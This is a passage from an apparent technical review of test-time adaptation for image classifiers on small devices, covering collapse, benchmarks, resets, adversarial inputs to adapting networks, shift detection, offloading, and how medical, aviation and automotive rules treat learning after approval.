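| None | 0 | 73% | 27% |
| 5 zebras | 1.07 | 89% | 52% |
| 10 zebras | 1.96 | 95% | 72% |
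| 10 zebras, then 5 impalas | 3.03 | 98% | 88% |

The network labels every zebra correctly, but adapting to those predictions makes it mislabel the impalas that follow as zebras. Each mislabeled impala then raises the offset further. A smaller step size only delays the error. With α = 0.1, the network starts to mislabel impalas after about 47 zebras instead of five.

An even mix of animals doesn't always prevent collapse either. If the bias b has drifted to 0.1, a zebra raises it by 0.206 and an impala lowers it by only 0.185, so b grows. If the pictures were clearer and contributed 2 and −2, the impala would change b more than the zebra, and b would return to zero. Collapse is therefore more likely when fog, noise or heavy compression has already made the network unsure.

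### Forgetting without labels

A camera that adapts to snow all winter may perform worse after the thaw than it did when it left the factory. In ordinary continual learning, a network can rehearse stored, labelled examples of its earlier tasks. Maharana and colleagues point out that an adapting device usually has no such examples, and that it mainly risks losing the general ability its developer checked before deployment.

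The simplest protection is to keep the original values and restore them when necessary. For the network of ten 16-channel layers in the earlier memory example, the 320 scales and offsets take 1.3 kB at 32 bits and can stay in flash. Restoring them also erases any useful adaptation. Elastic weight consolidation avoids this by limiting changes to important weights, but it needs more memory.

### Adapting from few pictures

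In most papers, researchers adapt a network and score it on the same stream of pictures. BoTTA, a benchmark by Danilowski and colleagues, assumes that a device adapts only occasionally, when it has resources to spare. The device collects unlabelled pictures, adapts on them in batches of 64, saves the adapted network and uses it without further changes. The benchmark covers TENT, SAR, SHOT, T3A and NOTE, which combines a balanced sample of recent pictures with normalisation that accounts for each picture.

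An unadapted ResNet-26 correctly classified 26.9% of CIFAR-10-C images with severe Gaussian noise. TENT and SAR did not improve accuracy with 512 images or fewer, perhaps because 512 images allow only eight updates. With 8,192 images, TENT reached 46.2% and SHOT about 74%. T3A never beat the unadapted network. A camera that takes 20 images a day would need 26 days to collect 512 images and more than a year to collect 8,192. As 96 by 96 pixel greyscale images, the two sets would take up 4.7 MB and 75 MB, so even the smaller one would need external storage on most microcontrollers.

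The results on PACS were similar. Adapting a ResNet-50 trained on photographs to art, cartoons or sketches with 128 pictures multiplied its accuracy by at most 1.17. With more pictures, SHOT roughly doubled accuracy in the best case, while SAR never improved it by more than 6%.

Adapting on more images can also lower accuracy. On a small vision transformer (ViT), SHOT reached 80% accuracy on noisy images after adapting on 4,096 of them, but only 72% after 8,192. TENT reached 78.5% after 8,192. Without labels, a device can't detect when accuracy has peaked, and keeping several versions of the network to choose from later would take more storage.

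Danilowski and colleagues also measured how much the usual test overstates a method's accuracy by scoring the network on the same pictures used to adapt it. After SHOT had adapted the ResNet-26 on 128 noisy pictures, the network scored 45.31% on those pictures but 37.05% on the full set of 10,000. Although SHOT never saw the labels, it had fitted the network to those 128 pictures. The lower figure is relevant for a device that will use the frozen network on new pictures.

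BoTTA reports lower scores than other papers mainly because it also freezes the normalisation statistics during testing. TENT normally recomputes these statistics from every test batch, which accounts for most of its improvement on CIFAR-10-C. BoTTA is therefore good evidence about occasional adaptation but weak evidence about how TENT performs when it runs continuously.

### Missing classes and mixed conditions

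In BoTTA's tests, adapting on only some of the classes could still raise accuracy across all of them. SHOT adapted a ResNet-26 on noisy pictures from two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and accuracy over all ten rose from 26.9% to 57.4%. With nine classes it passed 70%. On PACS, adapting on two of the seven classes gave 46.4% and adapting on six gave 68%. Each extra class also added pictures, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more classes from the effect of more pictures.

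Oddly, SHOT multiplied accuracy by 2.2 on the missing classes but only by 1.3 on the classes it had adapted on. Danilowski and colleagues think that SHOT's clustering repairs the features of all classes at once. SHOT's diversity term may also have limited the gain on the two classes present, since it favours an even spread of predictions over all ten. The choice of classes also affects these figures, because the unadapted network classified a large share of noisy pictures as "frog", which inflated its accuracy on any test set that included frogs.

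Mixed corruptions were a bigger problem. When the adaptation pictures had several types of corruption, no method clearly improved on the unadapted ResNet-26, and SHOT did worse than the unadapted network on the full test set. Danilowski and colleagues attribute this to SHOT's clusters, which mixed pictures from different conditions and gave them wrong pseudo-labels. But on PACS, SHOT did best when it adapted on three styles together. A device could first sort its pictures by condition, as DARDA does, and keep separate scales and offsets for each condition. In the ten-layer network, these would take 1.3 kB per condition, plus the memory for the sorter.

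A picture can also have several corruptions at once, such as frost, fog and snow. SHOT's accuracy fell from 79.9% with one corruption to 39.1% with three. Some of that drop would occur with any method, because three severe corruptions hide more of the picture than one does.

Danilowski and colleagues measured resource use on a Raspberry Pi 4B and a Jetson Orin Nano. On the Raspberry Pi, peak memory was 1.05 times that of plain inference for T3A and 1.08 times for SHOT. SAR used the most processor time. The memory increases are small compared with the earlier figures for backpropagation, probably because general-purpose software already takes up a lot of memory on such a board before adaptation starts. On a microcontroller, the same stored activations would be a much larger share of the total.

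### Streams that show one object at a time

BoTTA draws its adaptation images at random, whereas a real camera may film one animal for minutes. In *ADVMEM*, Alhuwaider, Alfarra and colleagues (2025) built a test of over 220,000 images in 21 classes from video clips that each follow a single object. They added corruptions and ran the adaptation methods, including SHOT-IM and RoTTA, on a ResNet-18 in batches of 64. SHOT-IM is SHOT without the pseudo-labels, and RoTTA adapts on a class-balanced store of recent images.

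| Method | Error, shuffled single frames | Error, whole clips in random order | Error, clips grouped by class |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 62.4% | – | – |
| TENT | 46.8% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| SHOT-IM | 39.3% | 94.7% | 95.1% |
| RoTTA | 53.4% | 51.3% | 79.3% |

Random guessing among 21 classes would be wrong about 95% of the time, so TENT and SHOT-IM had removed nearly all of the network's ability to classify. SHOT-IM was the best method on shuffled frames, so results on a shuffled benchmark can be a poor guide to performance on video.

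A balanced store limits how many examples it keeps of each class, so a long run of zebra pictures can't push out the impalas. But the store starts empty, so it has no examples of a class until that class first appears. Adding RoTTA's store to TENT lowered TENT's error only from 94.0% to 93.8%. Near-identical frames are also a problem. In a simpler test on CIFAR-10-C, RoTTA's error rose from 27.6% to 66.8% when the researchers filled each batch with duplicated pictures to imitate a clip, compared with 44.1% for the unadapted network.

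Before adaptation starts, ADVMEM fills the store with images of random noise, each altered until the network assigns it to a chosen class. The images would still look like noise to a person, but they give every class some weight in the updates. With clips in random order, ADVMEM cut SHOT-IM's error from 93.4% to 48.9% and TENT's from 93.8% to 78.9%. Filling the store with ordinary training images brought no improvement.

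When the clips were grouped by class, even RoTTA with a filled store had an error of 75.5%. Leaving the network alone would probably have been better, since its error on single frames was 62.4%. A store with one 224 by 224 pixel colour picture for each of the 21 classes also takes 3.2 MB, which is most of the RAM of an STM32N6. Making the synthetic pictures requires backpropagation, although a developer could make them before deployment.

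### Long streams and resets

Errors that are harmless over an hour can build up over a longer stream. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) studied this in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, mainly on Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), a benchmark in which one corruption of ImageNet pictures gradually changes into another. Its streams run to about 7 million pictures, which a video camera at 30 frames per second would produce in under three days, but a wildlife camera taking 20 pictures a day would need nearly a thousand years.

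The table gives a ResNet-50's accuracy at three levels of difficulty. ETA minimises entropy but skips images that are uncertain or too similar to earlier ones. ROID mixes some of the original weights back in as it adapts. Fixed resets restore the original parameters every 1,000 batches. ASR is Lim and colleagues' own method.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.9% | 16.9% | 1.3% |
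| ETA | 43.2% | 19.0% | 0.3% |
| ETA with fixed resets | 49.5% | 39.4% | 9.8% |
| ETA with ASR | 51.2% | 41.9% | 17.1% |
| ROID | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% |
| ROID with fixed resets | 49.7% | 40.1% | 15.4% |
| ROID with ASR | 51.4% | 42.8% | 22.2% |

Filtering needs almost no memory and saves computation, but it didn't stop ETA from collapsing. Lim and colleagues tracked ten classes on a hard stream where all classes were equally common. ETA predicted the ten normally at first, then abruptly stopped predicting any of them. Fixed resets prevented this, but each reset discarded the network's adaptation, so accuracy dropped until the network had adapted again. This is probably why resets slightly reduced ROID's accuracy on the easier streams.

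ASR resets the network only when its answers become unusually concentrated. It averages the class scores over a batch, converts the averages to probabilities p̄_c and computes

C = Σ p̄_c log p̄_c

This is the entropy formula without its minus sign, so C rises as the answers concentrate on fewer classes. When C exceeds its running average, ASR restores the original values in the layers nearest the output, where Lim and colleagues expect damage from wrong labels to begin. The further C is above the average, the more layers ASR restores. With ROID on one hard stream, the full method reached 21.4% accuracy, compared with 17.2% when resets came at fixed intervals and 16.0% when every reset covered all the layers.

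C also rises when the inputs really show a herd of zebras. Lim and colleagues reply that the running average rises too if the herd stays, and that an unnecessary reset does little harm. In one of their tests, a setting that caused more unnecessary resets improved accuracy. But that test used 1,000 classes, and models on small devices usually have far fewer. On a dataset with 109 classes, several methods lost accuracy over 20 rounds of the same four conditions. SAR's accuracy, for example, fell from 40.9% to 33.1%. Lim and colleagues suspect that predictions become lopsided more easily when there are fewer classes.

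Besides the original parameters, ASR keeps averages of the adapted parameters and of their importance, both since the last reset and across earlier resets. These four lists of averages would take about 5 kB for the scales and offsets of the ten-layer network. ASR also needs an extra forward pass on every batch to compare the adapted network's predictions with the original's.

The learning rate is another risk, and setting it automatically doesn't remove that risk. PALM, which adjusts its own learning rates, had 1.6% accuracy on the easy CCC streams, compared with 33.9% for the unadapted network. On a stream that cycled through four severe corruptions, PALM raised accuracy from 3.1% to 30.7%, so a developer who tested it only on those corruptions would not have seen the collapse. PALM differs from the other methods in more than its learning rates, so the comparison doesn't prove that they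 caused the collapse. ASR's settings came from a small part of the hard CCC data, which may favour it on that benchmark.

### When someone else controls some of the data

Adaptation also makes a network more vulnerable to attack. A malicious input to a frozen network can cause a wrong answer only for that input, but *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) showed that a malicious input to an adapting network can also change the answers for other people's unaltered pictures. It can shift the normalisation statistics that the whole batch shares, or steer an update to the weights. When 5% of a batch was malicious, the attacker could make the network give a chosen wrong answer for a chosen ImageNet-C picture over 92% of the time.

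That attacker knew the network's current weights and could see the rest of the batch, which is rarely realistic. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) assumed an attacker who knows only the original network and sees only the answers to their own inputs. The table shows the error on other users' pictures from CIFAR-10-C when the attacker spread the malicious inputs evenly through the stream. The unadapted network's error was 43.8%.

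| Method | Error without attack | Error under the most damaging evenly spread attack |
|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.7% | 73.9% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 45.2% |
| SAR | 18.9% | 26.8% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 19.1% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 18.3% |

Packing the malicious inputs into a short period did somewhat more damage, with errors of up to 74.9% for TENT, 51.0% for EATA and 20.9% for CoTTA.

CoTTA learns from a slowly changing average of its own past weights, averages predictions over altered copies of each image, and randomly resets some weights to their original values. These techniques made it very hard to attack, but CoTTA can still make a network worse. On the easy CCC streams it scored 17.5%, about half the accuracy of the unadapted network. It also needs three sets of weights, or 180 kB for a 60 kB network, although the original set can stay in flash.

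Su and colleagues then added defences one at a time to plain entropy minimisation. They tested the defences against malicious images that lead to uncertain predictions and against ones that lead to confident but wrong predictions.

| Defences | Error, "unsure" attack | Error, "confidently wrong" attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9% | 54.1% |
| Skip uncertain pictures | 35.9% | 46.2% |
| Also require agreement with altered copies | 20.1% | 24.0% |
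| Also average the weights over time | 19.8% | 20.2% |

Skipping uncertain pictures takes no extra memory but does not stop most of the confident attack. Checking altered copies removes most of the remaining damage but requires extra passes through the network. The averaged weights need a second copy of whatever the device adapts, which is only 1.3 kB for the ten-layer network's scales and offsets.

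The scenario in these experiments is a shared service with many users. To attack a single wildlife camera, someone would have to control what it sees or tamper with its data. The risk is greater if devices share their adapted weights, because one compromised camera could then affect the whole fleet.

*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Koziak and Guo, 2026) introduces SAFER, a newer defence that makes four randomly altered copies of each picture. SAFER compares the predictions for the original and the copies, discards the one that agrees least with the others, and adapts on a weighted average of the rest. When every picture in PACS was malicious, it raised TENT's accuracy from 27.8% to 79.8%. On clean pictures it lowered accuracy by less than a point, except on parts of Office-Home, where the loss reached several points.

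Adaptation caused only some of the damage that SAFER repaired. The same malicious pictures cut an unadapted network's accuracy to about 38%, so TENT accounted for roughly ten points of the loss. JPEG compression of each picture before adaptation achieved most of SAFER's benefit, raising TENT's accuracy to 75.8%. On a small device there is a strong case for trying compression first, because SAFER takes about five times the computation and has to store activations for all five versions. Koziak and Guo found that SAFER's protection collapsed when an attacker designed the pictures to account for its random alterations.

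## When and where should adaptation run?

A device that adapts continuously keeps using energy and gives errors more chances to build up, but one that adapts rarely may run for weeks with weights that no longer suit its surroundings. The developer therefore has to decide when the device should adapt and where the computation should run, since a phone or a server can do some of it.

### Every batch, on a schedule or on demand

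Most of the TTA methods described so far adapt on every batch, so the device doesn't have to detect whether conditions have changed, but most of the work is wasted when they haven't. Periodic adaptation, which BoTTA assumes, waits until the device has resources to spare. Its energy use is predictable, but a camera that adapts every Sunday will run with the wrong weights for most of a week if fog arrives on Monday. On-demand adaptation runs only after the device detects a shift.

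Ma, Kwon and Ma (2025) argue for on-demand adaptation in *EmbodiTTA*. In one of their tests, a network's accuracy at recognising objects in a video fell from 94% to 49% when the camera moved from indoors to outdoors, although the objects were the same. Accuracy had been stable for about 3,000 frames before the move, so adapting on those frames would have gained little.

With the other parts of their system switched off, they also compared three schedules on a stream of 150,000 CIFAR-10-C images in which the corruption changed every 10,000 images.

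| When the network adapted | Images used for adaptation | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| On every image | 150,000 | 78.2% |
| On the first 128 images of each corruption | about 1,920 | 77.8% |
| On 128 images after each detected shift | about 1,660 | 77.0% |

Adapting on about 1% of the images therefore lost only 1.2 points. A real device couldn't follow the middle schedule, because the researchers supplied the moment each corruption began. But it shows that nearly all the saving comes from stopping after 128 images, so the detector is needed mainly to find when to start. Ma and colleagues did not test a timetable that ignores the corruptions, which would have been a useful comparison for developers.

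### Detecting a shift without labels

Ma and colleagues detect shifts from the entropy of the network's predictions, which tended to rise as accuracy fell in their tests. Entropy varies a lot from one picture to the next, so they keep a running average:

E_t = 0.995 · E_(t−1) + 0.005 · x_t

Here x_t is the entropy of the prediction for picture t. After each adaptation, the device records a baseline for E over roughly the next 100 pictures. It adapts again when E exceeds that baseline by five times E's standard deviation under stable conditions. On CIFAR-10-C that standard deviation was 0.012, so the threshold was 0.06 above the baseline. The detector needs a few stored numbers and a little arithmetic per picture.

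The threshold determines how long detection takes. If a shift raises the average entropy by Δ, then after n pictures the running average has risen by Δ(1 − 0.995ⁿ). Ignoring random variation, the delays are as follows:

| Rise in average entropy | Delay with a threshold of 0.06 | Delay with a threshold of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 45 pictures | 21 pictures |
| 0.10 | 183 pictures | 71 pictures |
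| 0.05 | never detected | 183 pictures |

A lower threshold catches smaller shifts sooner, but random variation also crosses it more often and causes false alarms. On the CIFAR-10-C stream, lowering the threshold from 0.06 to 0.03 increased the number of adaptations from 13 to 19. There were only 15 corruptions, so at least four of the 19 were repeats or false alarms. Average accuracy still rose from 78.0% to 80.1%, which suggests the extra adaptations did no harm here beyond using energy. Raising the threshold to 0.07 lowered accuracy to 75.5%.

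Over ten random orderings of the corruptions, the detector missed an average of 1.2 shifts per stream and raised one false alarm in total. In the main test, it missed two shifts, from Gaussian noise to shot noise and from motion blur to zoom blur. Accuracy rose after both, so adaptation was unnecessary.

Detecting a change took an average of 459 images. That is 15 seconds of video at 30 frames per second, but more than three weeks for a wildlife camera that takes 20 images a day. The delay did little damage in the test because each corruption lasted for 10,000 images. If conditions changed every 1,000 images, the device would process nearly half of each 1,000 before detecting the change.

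The detector also misses some failures, since entropy stays low when a network is confidently wrong or collapsing. It could also raise a false alarm if a herd of a hard-to-recognise species kept entropy high for hours in clear weather. The streams in these tests didn't contain such long runs of one species. A developer who measures the normal variation in entropy on shuffled pictures will probably set the threshold too low for a real camera.

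Another approach compares the average features of recent pictures with those recorded earlier. This can reveal a shift even when the network stays confident. Ma and colleagues object that existing detectors of this kind need large batches. A running average updated one picture at a time might avoid that, but it would detect shifts more slowly. Harmless shifts and passing herds also change the features, so false alarms remain a problem.

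### Where to start, and what to update

Adapting after a detected shift is harder than adapting continually in one respect, because the network has further to go. The system in *EmbodiTTA*, which an earlier version of the paper called OD-TTA, therefore begins by looking for a better starting point:

1. The device collects between 128 and 512 pictures from the new conditions.
2. It computes their average features at the network's second normalisation layer.
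3. It compares these averages with those of several stored sets of normalisation layers, and loads the closest set.
4. It runs the pictures forwards in batches of 16 and blends their means and variances into the loaded statistics.
5. It adjusts the scales and offsets by entropy minimisation, one picture at a time, and skips pictures with uncertain predictions.

The developer can prepare the stored sets by grouping training pictures with similar features and using their labels to adapt the normalisation layers to each group. Alternatively, the device can build up the sets by saving the result of each adaptation.

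Accuracy can depend heavily on the starting point. On snowy pictures, a network already adapted to brightness scored 85.2%, while one adapted to Gaussian noise scored 61.3%. When the network adapted on one picture at a time, starting from the closest stored set instead of the previous one raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 27.8% to 34.6%, but it made no real difference with batches of 64 on CIFAR-10-C. Each set takes 480 kB for a ResNet-50 but would take only about 2.6 kB for the ten-layer network in the earlier memory example.

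The last two steps are separate because only the statistics need large batches and only the scales and offsets need backpropagation. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation via Decoupled BN Update For Edge Devices* (2026) presents this separation as a method in its own right and reports accuracy gains of up to 14.5% with small batches. In the earlier version of their paper, Ma and colleagues found that separating the steps beat ordinary adaptation on the same few pictures by 1.7%.

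On a small network, the larger forward batch could become the memory limit. In the ten-layer example, backpropagation on one picture stores about 0.64 MB of activations at 32 bits. Running 16 pictures forwards together needs about 2.1 MB, because the device must hold one layer's input and output for all of them. A microcontroller could instead process the pictures one at a time and keep a running average of the statistics. Deep networks such as ResNet-50 have so many layers that backpropagation on one picture takes more memory than running the batch forwards.

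### Accuracy, memory and energy

Ma and colleagues tested their system with a ResNet-50 and one image per update, mostly on a Jetson Orin Nano. EATA-C and MECTA are newer methods based on entropy minimisation. MECTA's redesigned normalisation layer saves memory.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 59.5% | 26.9% | 242 MB |
| EATA-C | 23.7% | 1.0% | 506 MB |
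| MECTA | 65.0% | 12.0% | 378 MB |
| RoTTA | 66.2% | 32.8% | 2,829 MB |
| SAR | 68.3% | 35.1% | 429 MB |
| EmbodiTTA | 78.0% | 33.8% | 414 MB |

On the indoor and outdoor videos, EmbodiTTA raised accuracy from 69.9% to 83.7%, and SAR reached 76.8%. SAR used a version of ResNet-50 with group normalisation, so its results reflect a different network as well as a different method.

On a sequence of 10,000 pictures from one new condition, EmbodiTTA took 239 seconds, EATA-C 453 and MECTA 1,600. The paper's headline speed-up of 6.7 times is relative to MECTA, the slowest method. Compared with EATA-C, EmbodiTTA was 1.9 times as fast and used 47.2% less energy.

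The savings depend on shifts being rare. With only 1,000 images, EmbodiTTA and EATA-C both took 47 seconds. The published times fit a pattern of about 21 milliseconds per image plus 26 seconds for adaptation. If the device can't make predictions while it adapts, it would miss almost 800 frames of video at 30 frames per second.

Re-estimating only the statistics has long been the low-energy choice. Bhardwaj, Diffenderfer and colleagues measured adaptation on three small computers in *Benchmarking Test-Time Unsupervised Deep Neural Network Adaptation on Edge Devices* (2022). Their best compromise, which updated only the statistics, still added about 213 milliseconds of adaptation time on a Jetson Xavier NX. The most accurate combination, which used backpropagation and a larger network, had 5.6% less error but took 220 times as long and used 114 times as much energy.

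### Keeping up with a camera

At 30 frames a second, a new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds. If inference takes 20 ms, the device has 13 ms to spare. If adaptation adds another 60 ms, each frame takes 80 ms, so the device can process only 12.5 frames a second and has to skip the other 17.5.

Suppose adaptation raises accuracy from 50% to 70%. If a skipped frame counts as a wrong answer, the device is right on 29% of all frames, compared with 50% without adaptation. Even with perfect accuracy, it would be right on only 42%. Skipped frames matter less when the scene changes slowly. A wildlife camera loses little by skipping frames because a zebra may stand in view for several seconds, but a pedestrian may be in front of a car only briefly.

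The device could instead adapt on every fifth frame. Processing five frames then takes 5 × 20 + 60 = 160 ms, just under the 167 ms in which they arrive. The device loses no frames if it can store two while adaptation runs, but for one frame in five, the output is ready 67 ms after the frame arrives instead of 20 ms.

On-demand adaptation on 128 frames takes about 10 seconds at 80 ms per frame, and the device skips around 180 frames in that time. If it adapts once an hour, it skips less than 0.2% of the frames, though all of them come soon after a shift. The software could avoid skipping any frames by dividing the 7.7 seconds of extra work into pieces that fit into the spare 13 ms per frame. Adaptation would then take about 19 seconds.

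Training and inference are difficult to run on the same processor because they compete for memory and computing time. *Towards Deployable On-Device Machine Learning Systems* (Li, 2026) presents software that overlaps the two on one accelerator while trying to meet deadlines, and controllers that change how often a device updates its model as its data and power supply change.

### When late answers lose value

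Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026), in *Tempora*, measured how time limits change the ranking of adaptation methods. With hard deadlines, batches arrive at a fixed rate and the device loses those it can't process. The score is

utility = share of batches answered × accuracy on those batches

The main tests ran a ResNet-50 on a desktop graphics card, using ImageNet-C images in batches of 64. The table shows the strictest setting, where batches arrive about as fast as the unadapted network can process them. CMF trains on reliable predictions and pulls the weights back towards their original values.

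| Method | Accuracy with no time limit | Batches answered | Utility with deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.2% | 100% | 18.2% |
| New normalisation statistics | 31.7% | 97.2% | 30.8% |
| TENT | 42.9% | 41.2% | 16.6% |
| ETA | 48.4% | 41.0% | 18.7% |
| CMF | 49.1% | 25.1% | 11.5% |
| SAR | 44.1% | 20.6% | 7.8% |

CMF was the most accurate method without a time limit, but under strict deadlines it did worse than no adaptation. It ranked first again when batches arrived a quarter as often. Sreeram and colleagues also tested interactive use, where an answer gradually loses value with delay, and a setting with limited adaptation time. Of the 240 combinations of corruption and time limit, CMF ranked first in 29 and ETA in 103.

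In the budget test, the network had to freeze after one second of adaptation, and all but one of the methods that use backpropagation then fell to 0.1% accuracy. These methods had replaced the source statistics with ones estimated from too few batches. Keeping the source statistics raised ETA's score on impulse noise from 0.5% to 22.7%. A developer who stops adaptation to save energy should therefore check which statistics the frozen network will use.

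The ranking of methods also changes with the hardware. On a Raspberry Pi 5 running a ResNet-18, TENT's extra work took 2.7 times as long as inference, while on the graphics card the two took about the same time. When batches arrived at half the maximum rate, TENT scored 79.7% on the graphics card and 47.4% on the Raspberry Pi. Re-estimating the statistics scored 77.2% on both devices.

Alfarra and colleagues found in 2024 that simple, fast methods overtake slower ones when data keep arriving. In their main test, slow methods adapted on fewer batches, and a second copy of the model made the predictions for the batches they skipped. Sreeram and colleagues object that a small device may not be able to run a second copy. They also point out that the earlier test tied the arrival rate to the model's own speed, whereas a real camera has a fixed frame rate.

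### Moving the work off the device

Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that tight deadlines may rule out adapting through a cloud service. But a connected device can keep using its old weights while another computer prepares new ones.

Corti, Becker and Saukh (2026), in *No Frames, Just Frequencies*, designed such a system for smart glasses, whose camera may see faces, screens and other private things. The glasses never send a picture. It works like this:

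1. The glasses summarise how strongly a frame varies at coarse and fine scales. Noise adds fine variation, for example, and blur removes it. The summary takes 192 to 708 bytes for a frame of 150,528 bytes.
2. They send the summary to a nearby host, such as a phone.
3. A small network on the host estimates which mixture of brightness change, blur, noise and digital distortion would produce that summary.
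4. The host applies the same mixture to clean, labelled pictures that it already stores.
5. It trains a copy of the glasses' network on these pictures, changing only the normalisation layers' scales and offsets and the first block of layers.
6. It sends the changed weights back.

The host's pictures have labels, so training doesn't depend on the network's own predictions. On mixed corruptions of ImageNet pictures, a small convolutional network's accuracy rose from 38.0% to 59.3%. It reached 60.9% when the host knew the true mixture. Accuracy at detecting whether a picture contains a person rose from 65.3% to 72.8%, whereas entropy minimisation lowered it.

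Corti and colleagues timed the person-detection version on a microcontroller board with the same class of processor as one commercial pair of glasses. A single adaptation took about 85 seconds with a laptop as host and about five minutes with a phone. The microcontroller's part took 38 ms, and sending the summary and receiving the 22 kB update would take an estimated 0.14 seconds over Bluetooth. Adaptation at this speed suits a lighting change that lasts all afternoon, but not a walk through a dim corridor. The energy used by the host is unknown.

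Privacy is a better argument for this design than bandwidth. Each adaptation needs only one summary, and even a whole uncompressed frame would take only 0.9 seconds to send at the same Bluetooth speed. The summaries leak a little information. An eavesdropper's classifier could use one to tell whether a person was present with 58.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

The host can only imitate shifts that the developer has modelled. The system covers ten kinds of corruption, which don't include fog or motion blur, and every test mixture was also used to train the host's classifier. If a wildlife camera moved to a reserve with different trees and animals, the host would try to match the change with a mixture of blur and noise.

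The usual alternative is an over-the-air update. Devices upload pictures, people label them, and the developer retrains the network, tests it and sends the new weights to the whole fleet. This can handle new species and backgrounds as well as bad weather. But it exposes the pictures to the developer and needs a connection in both directions, although the weights may be small. A 60 kB network would take about 0.4 seconds to send over the same Bluetooth link.

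Labelling and testing are likely to take far longer than that, so the two approaches work well together. A shift detector could select the pictures worth uploading, and the device could use temporary statistics until the update arrives. For a camera with no connection, a ranger could collect the pictures and install the new weights when changing the battery.

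## How can an adapting device be kept safe?

Regulators usually approve a safety-critical device based on tests in which the manufacturer runs a fixed network on many examples. The results are evidence about the product because it has the same weights. An adapting device's weights change with its first update, so it then runs a network that nobody has tested. Each device also learns from different data, so 10,000 heart monitors that update weekly produce 520,000 new networks in a year.

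Freezing the network avoids this problem, but the approval then depends on the data in use resembling the test data. Wang and colleagues' brain-signal network did no better than chance on a new wearer, whose data didn't resemble the test data. Rules for medical devices, aircraft and cars treat these two risks differently.

### What the rules allow

The documents also differ in legal force. Guidance describes how a regulator expects to apply the law, and a manufacturer may choose another way to comply. Industry bodies write voluntary standards, which matter mainly because regulators, courts and customers treat them as good practice.

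| Field | Document | Legal force in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, US | Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | binding law |
| Medical devices, US | FDA guidance on change control plans for AI | non-binding guidance |
| Medical devices, EU | AI Act | binding law, but the main duties for devices start in August 2028 |
| Aviation, EU | EASA's first AI proposal (NPA 2025-07) | proposal |
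| Aviation, EU | EASA's concept papers | non-binding guidance |
| Aviation, international | ED-324/ARP6983 | draft of a voluntary standard |
| Road vehicles | ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | voluntary standards |
| Road vehicles | UN Regulation 156 | binding in countries that apply it |

For medical devices, US law is the most open to learning after approval. Section 515C, which Congress added in December 2022, lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024) describes such a plan as documentation of what will change and how the manufacturer will assess the changes. For AI, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan include a description of the planned modifications, a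 method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that a change outside the plan may still need a new application.

The guidance covers changes that software makes automatically, which National Law Review equates with continuous learning. The changes may also differ between clinics or individual patients, according to Healthcare Dive, but they must be specific enough for the manufacturer to verify and validate. A plan to adjust one small classifier to the device's wearer, within stated limits and after stated tests, has a better chance of meeting this requirement than a plan to adapt to whatever the device encounters, which would presumably fail.

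The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system that continues to learn doesn't need a new conformity assessment for changes that its provider specified in advance and documented in the initial assessment. Article 15(4) also requires reducing the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. A network that trains on its own pseudo-labels creates a very similar risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists AI-based safety components of products among the high-risk uses.

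These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. A 2026 amendment moved the date for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to the law firm CMS. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Commission can now limit how far the Act applies where medical-device law has similar requirements for AI. It also reports that machinery no longer falls directly under the Act, though the Commission can add AI requirements to the machinery rules. A manufacturer designing an adaptive heart monitor today therefore doesn't know exactly which EU requirements it will face.

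**Aviation.** The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) plans to prohibit models from learning in service, at least for now. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency on its first AI proposal: "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments". Developers would train models offline and release new versions through a controlled, documented process, and operators would monitor performance in service. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had yet to publish its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

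EASA's earlier guidance shows how far adaptive systems are from approval. Aviation engineers grade components from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. In the second issue of its concept paper, from 2024, EASA says it will at first accept supervised learning only at level C or below, and unsupervised learning only at level D. Test-time adaptation learns without labels, so it would probably face the stricter limit even if EASA allowed learning in flight. Engineers can often give a component a lower grade when an independent one backs it up, but EASA excludes this for machine learning, so the adaptive network would have to meet the full requirements even with a reliable fallback.

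The planned industry standard, ED-324, is equally narrow. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), which are writing it, limited its first issue to non-adaptive, supervised machine learning up to level C when they presented the draft. EUROCAE (2026) still listed the standard as under development in its annual report.

For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise because a function works as built but is not good enough for the situation, as when a network misreads a foggy road. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, extends both to AI. All three rely on a safety argument about a particular design. A manufacturer that changes a released system has to analyse the effects first, which is difficult when the car itself makes the change.

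Under UN Regulation 156, which governs software updates, a vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or reach a safe state if an update fails. But the regulation defines an update as a package that upgrades software to a new version, and it is unclear whether weights that a car learns by itself would count.

### Limits, checks and a way back

Under a change control plan, the regulator approves both the network and a procedure for changing it. The device must then follow that procedure reliably without an engineer present.

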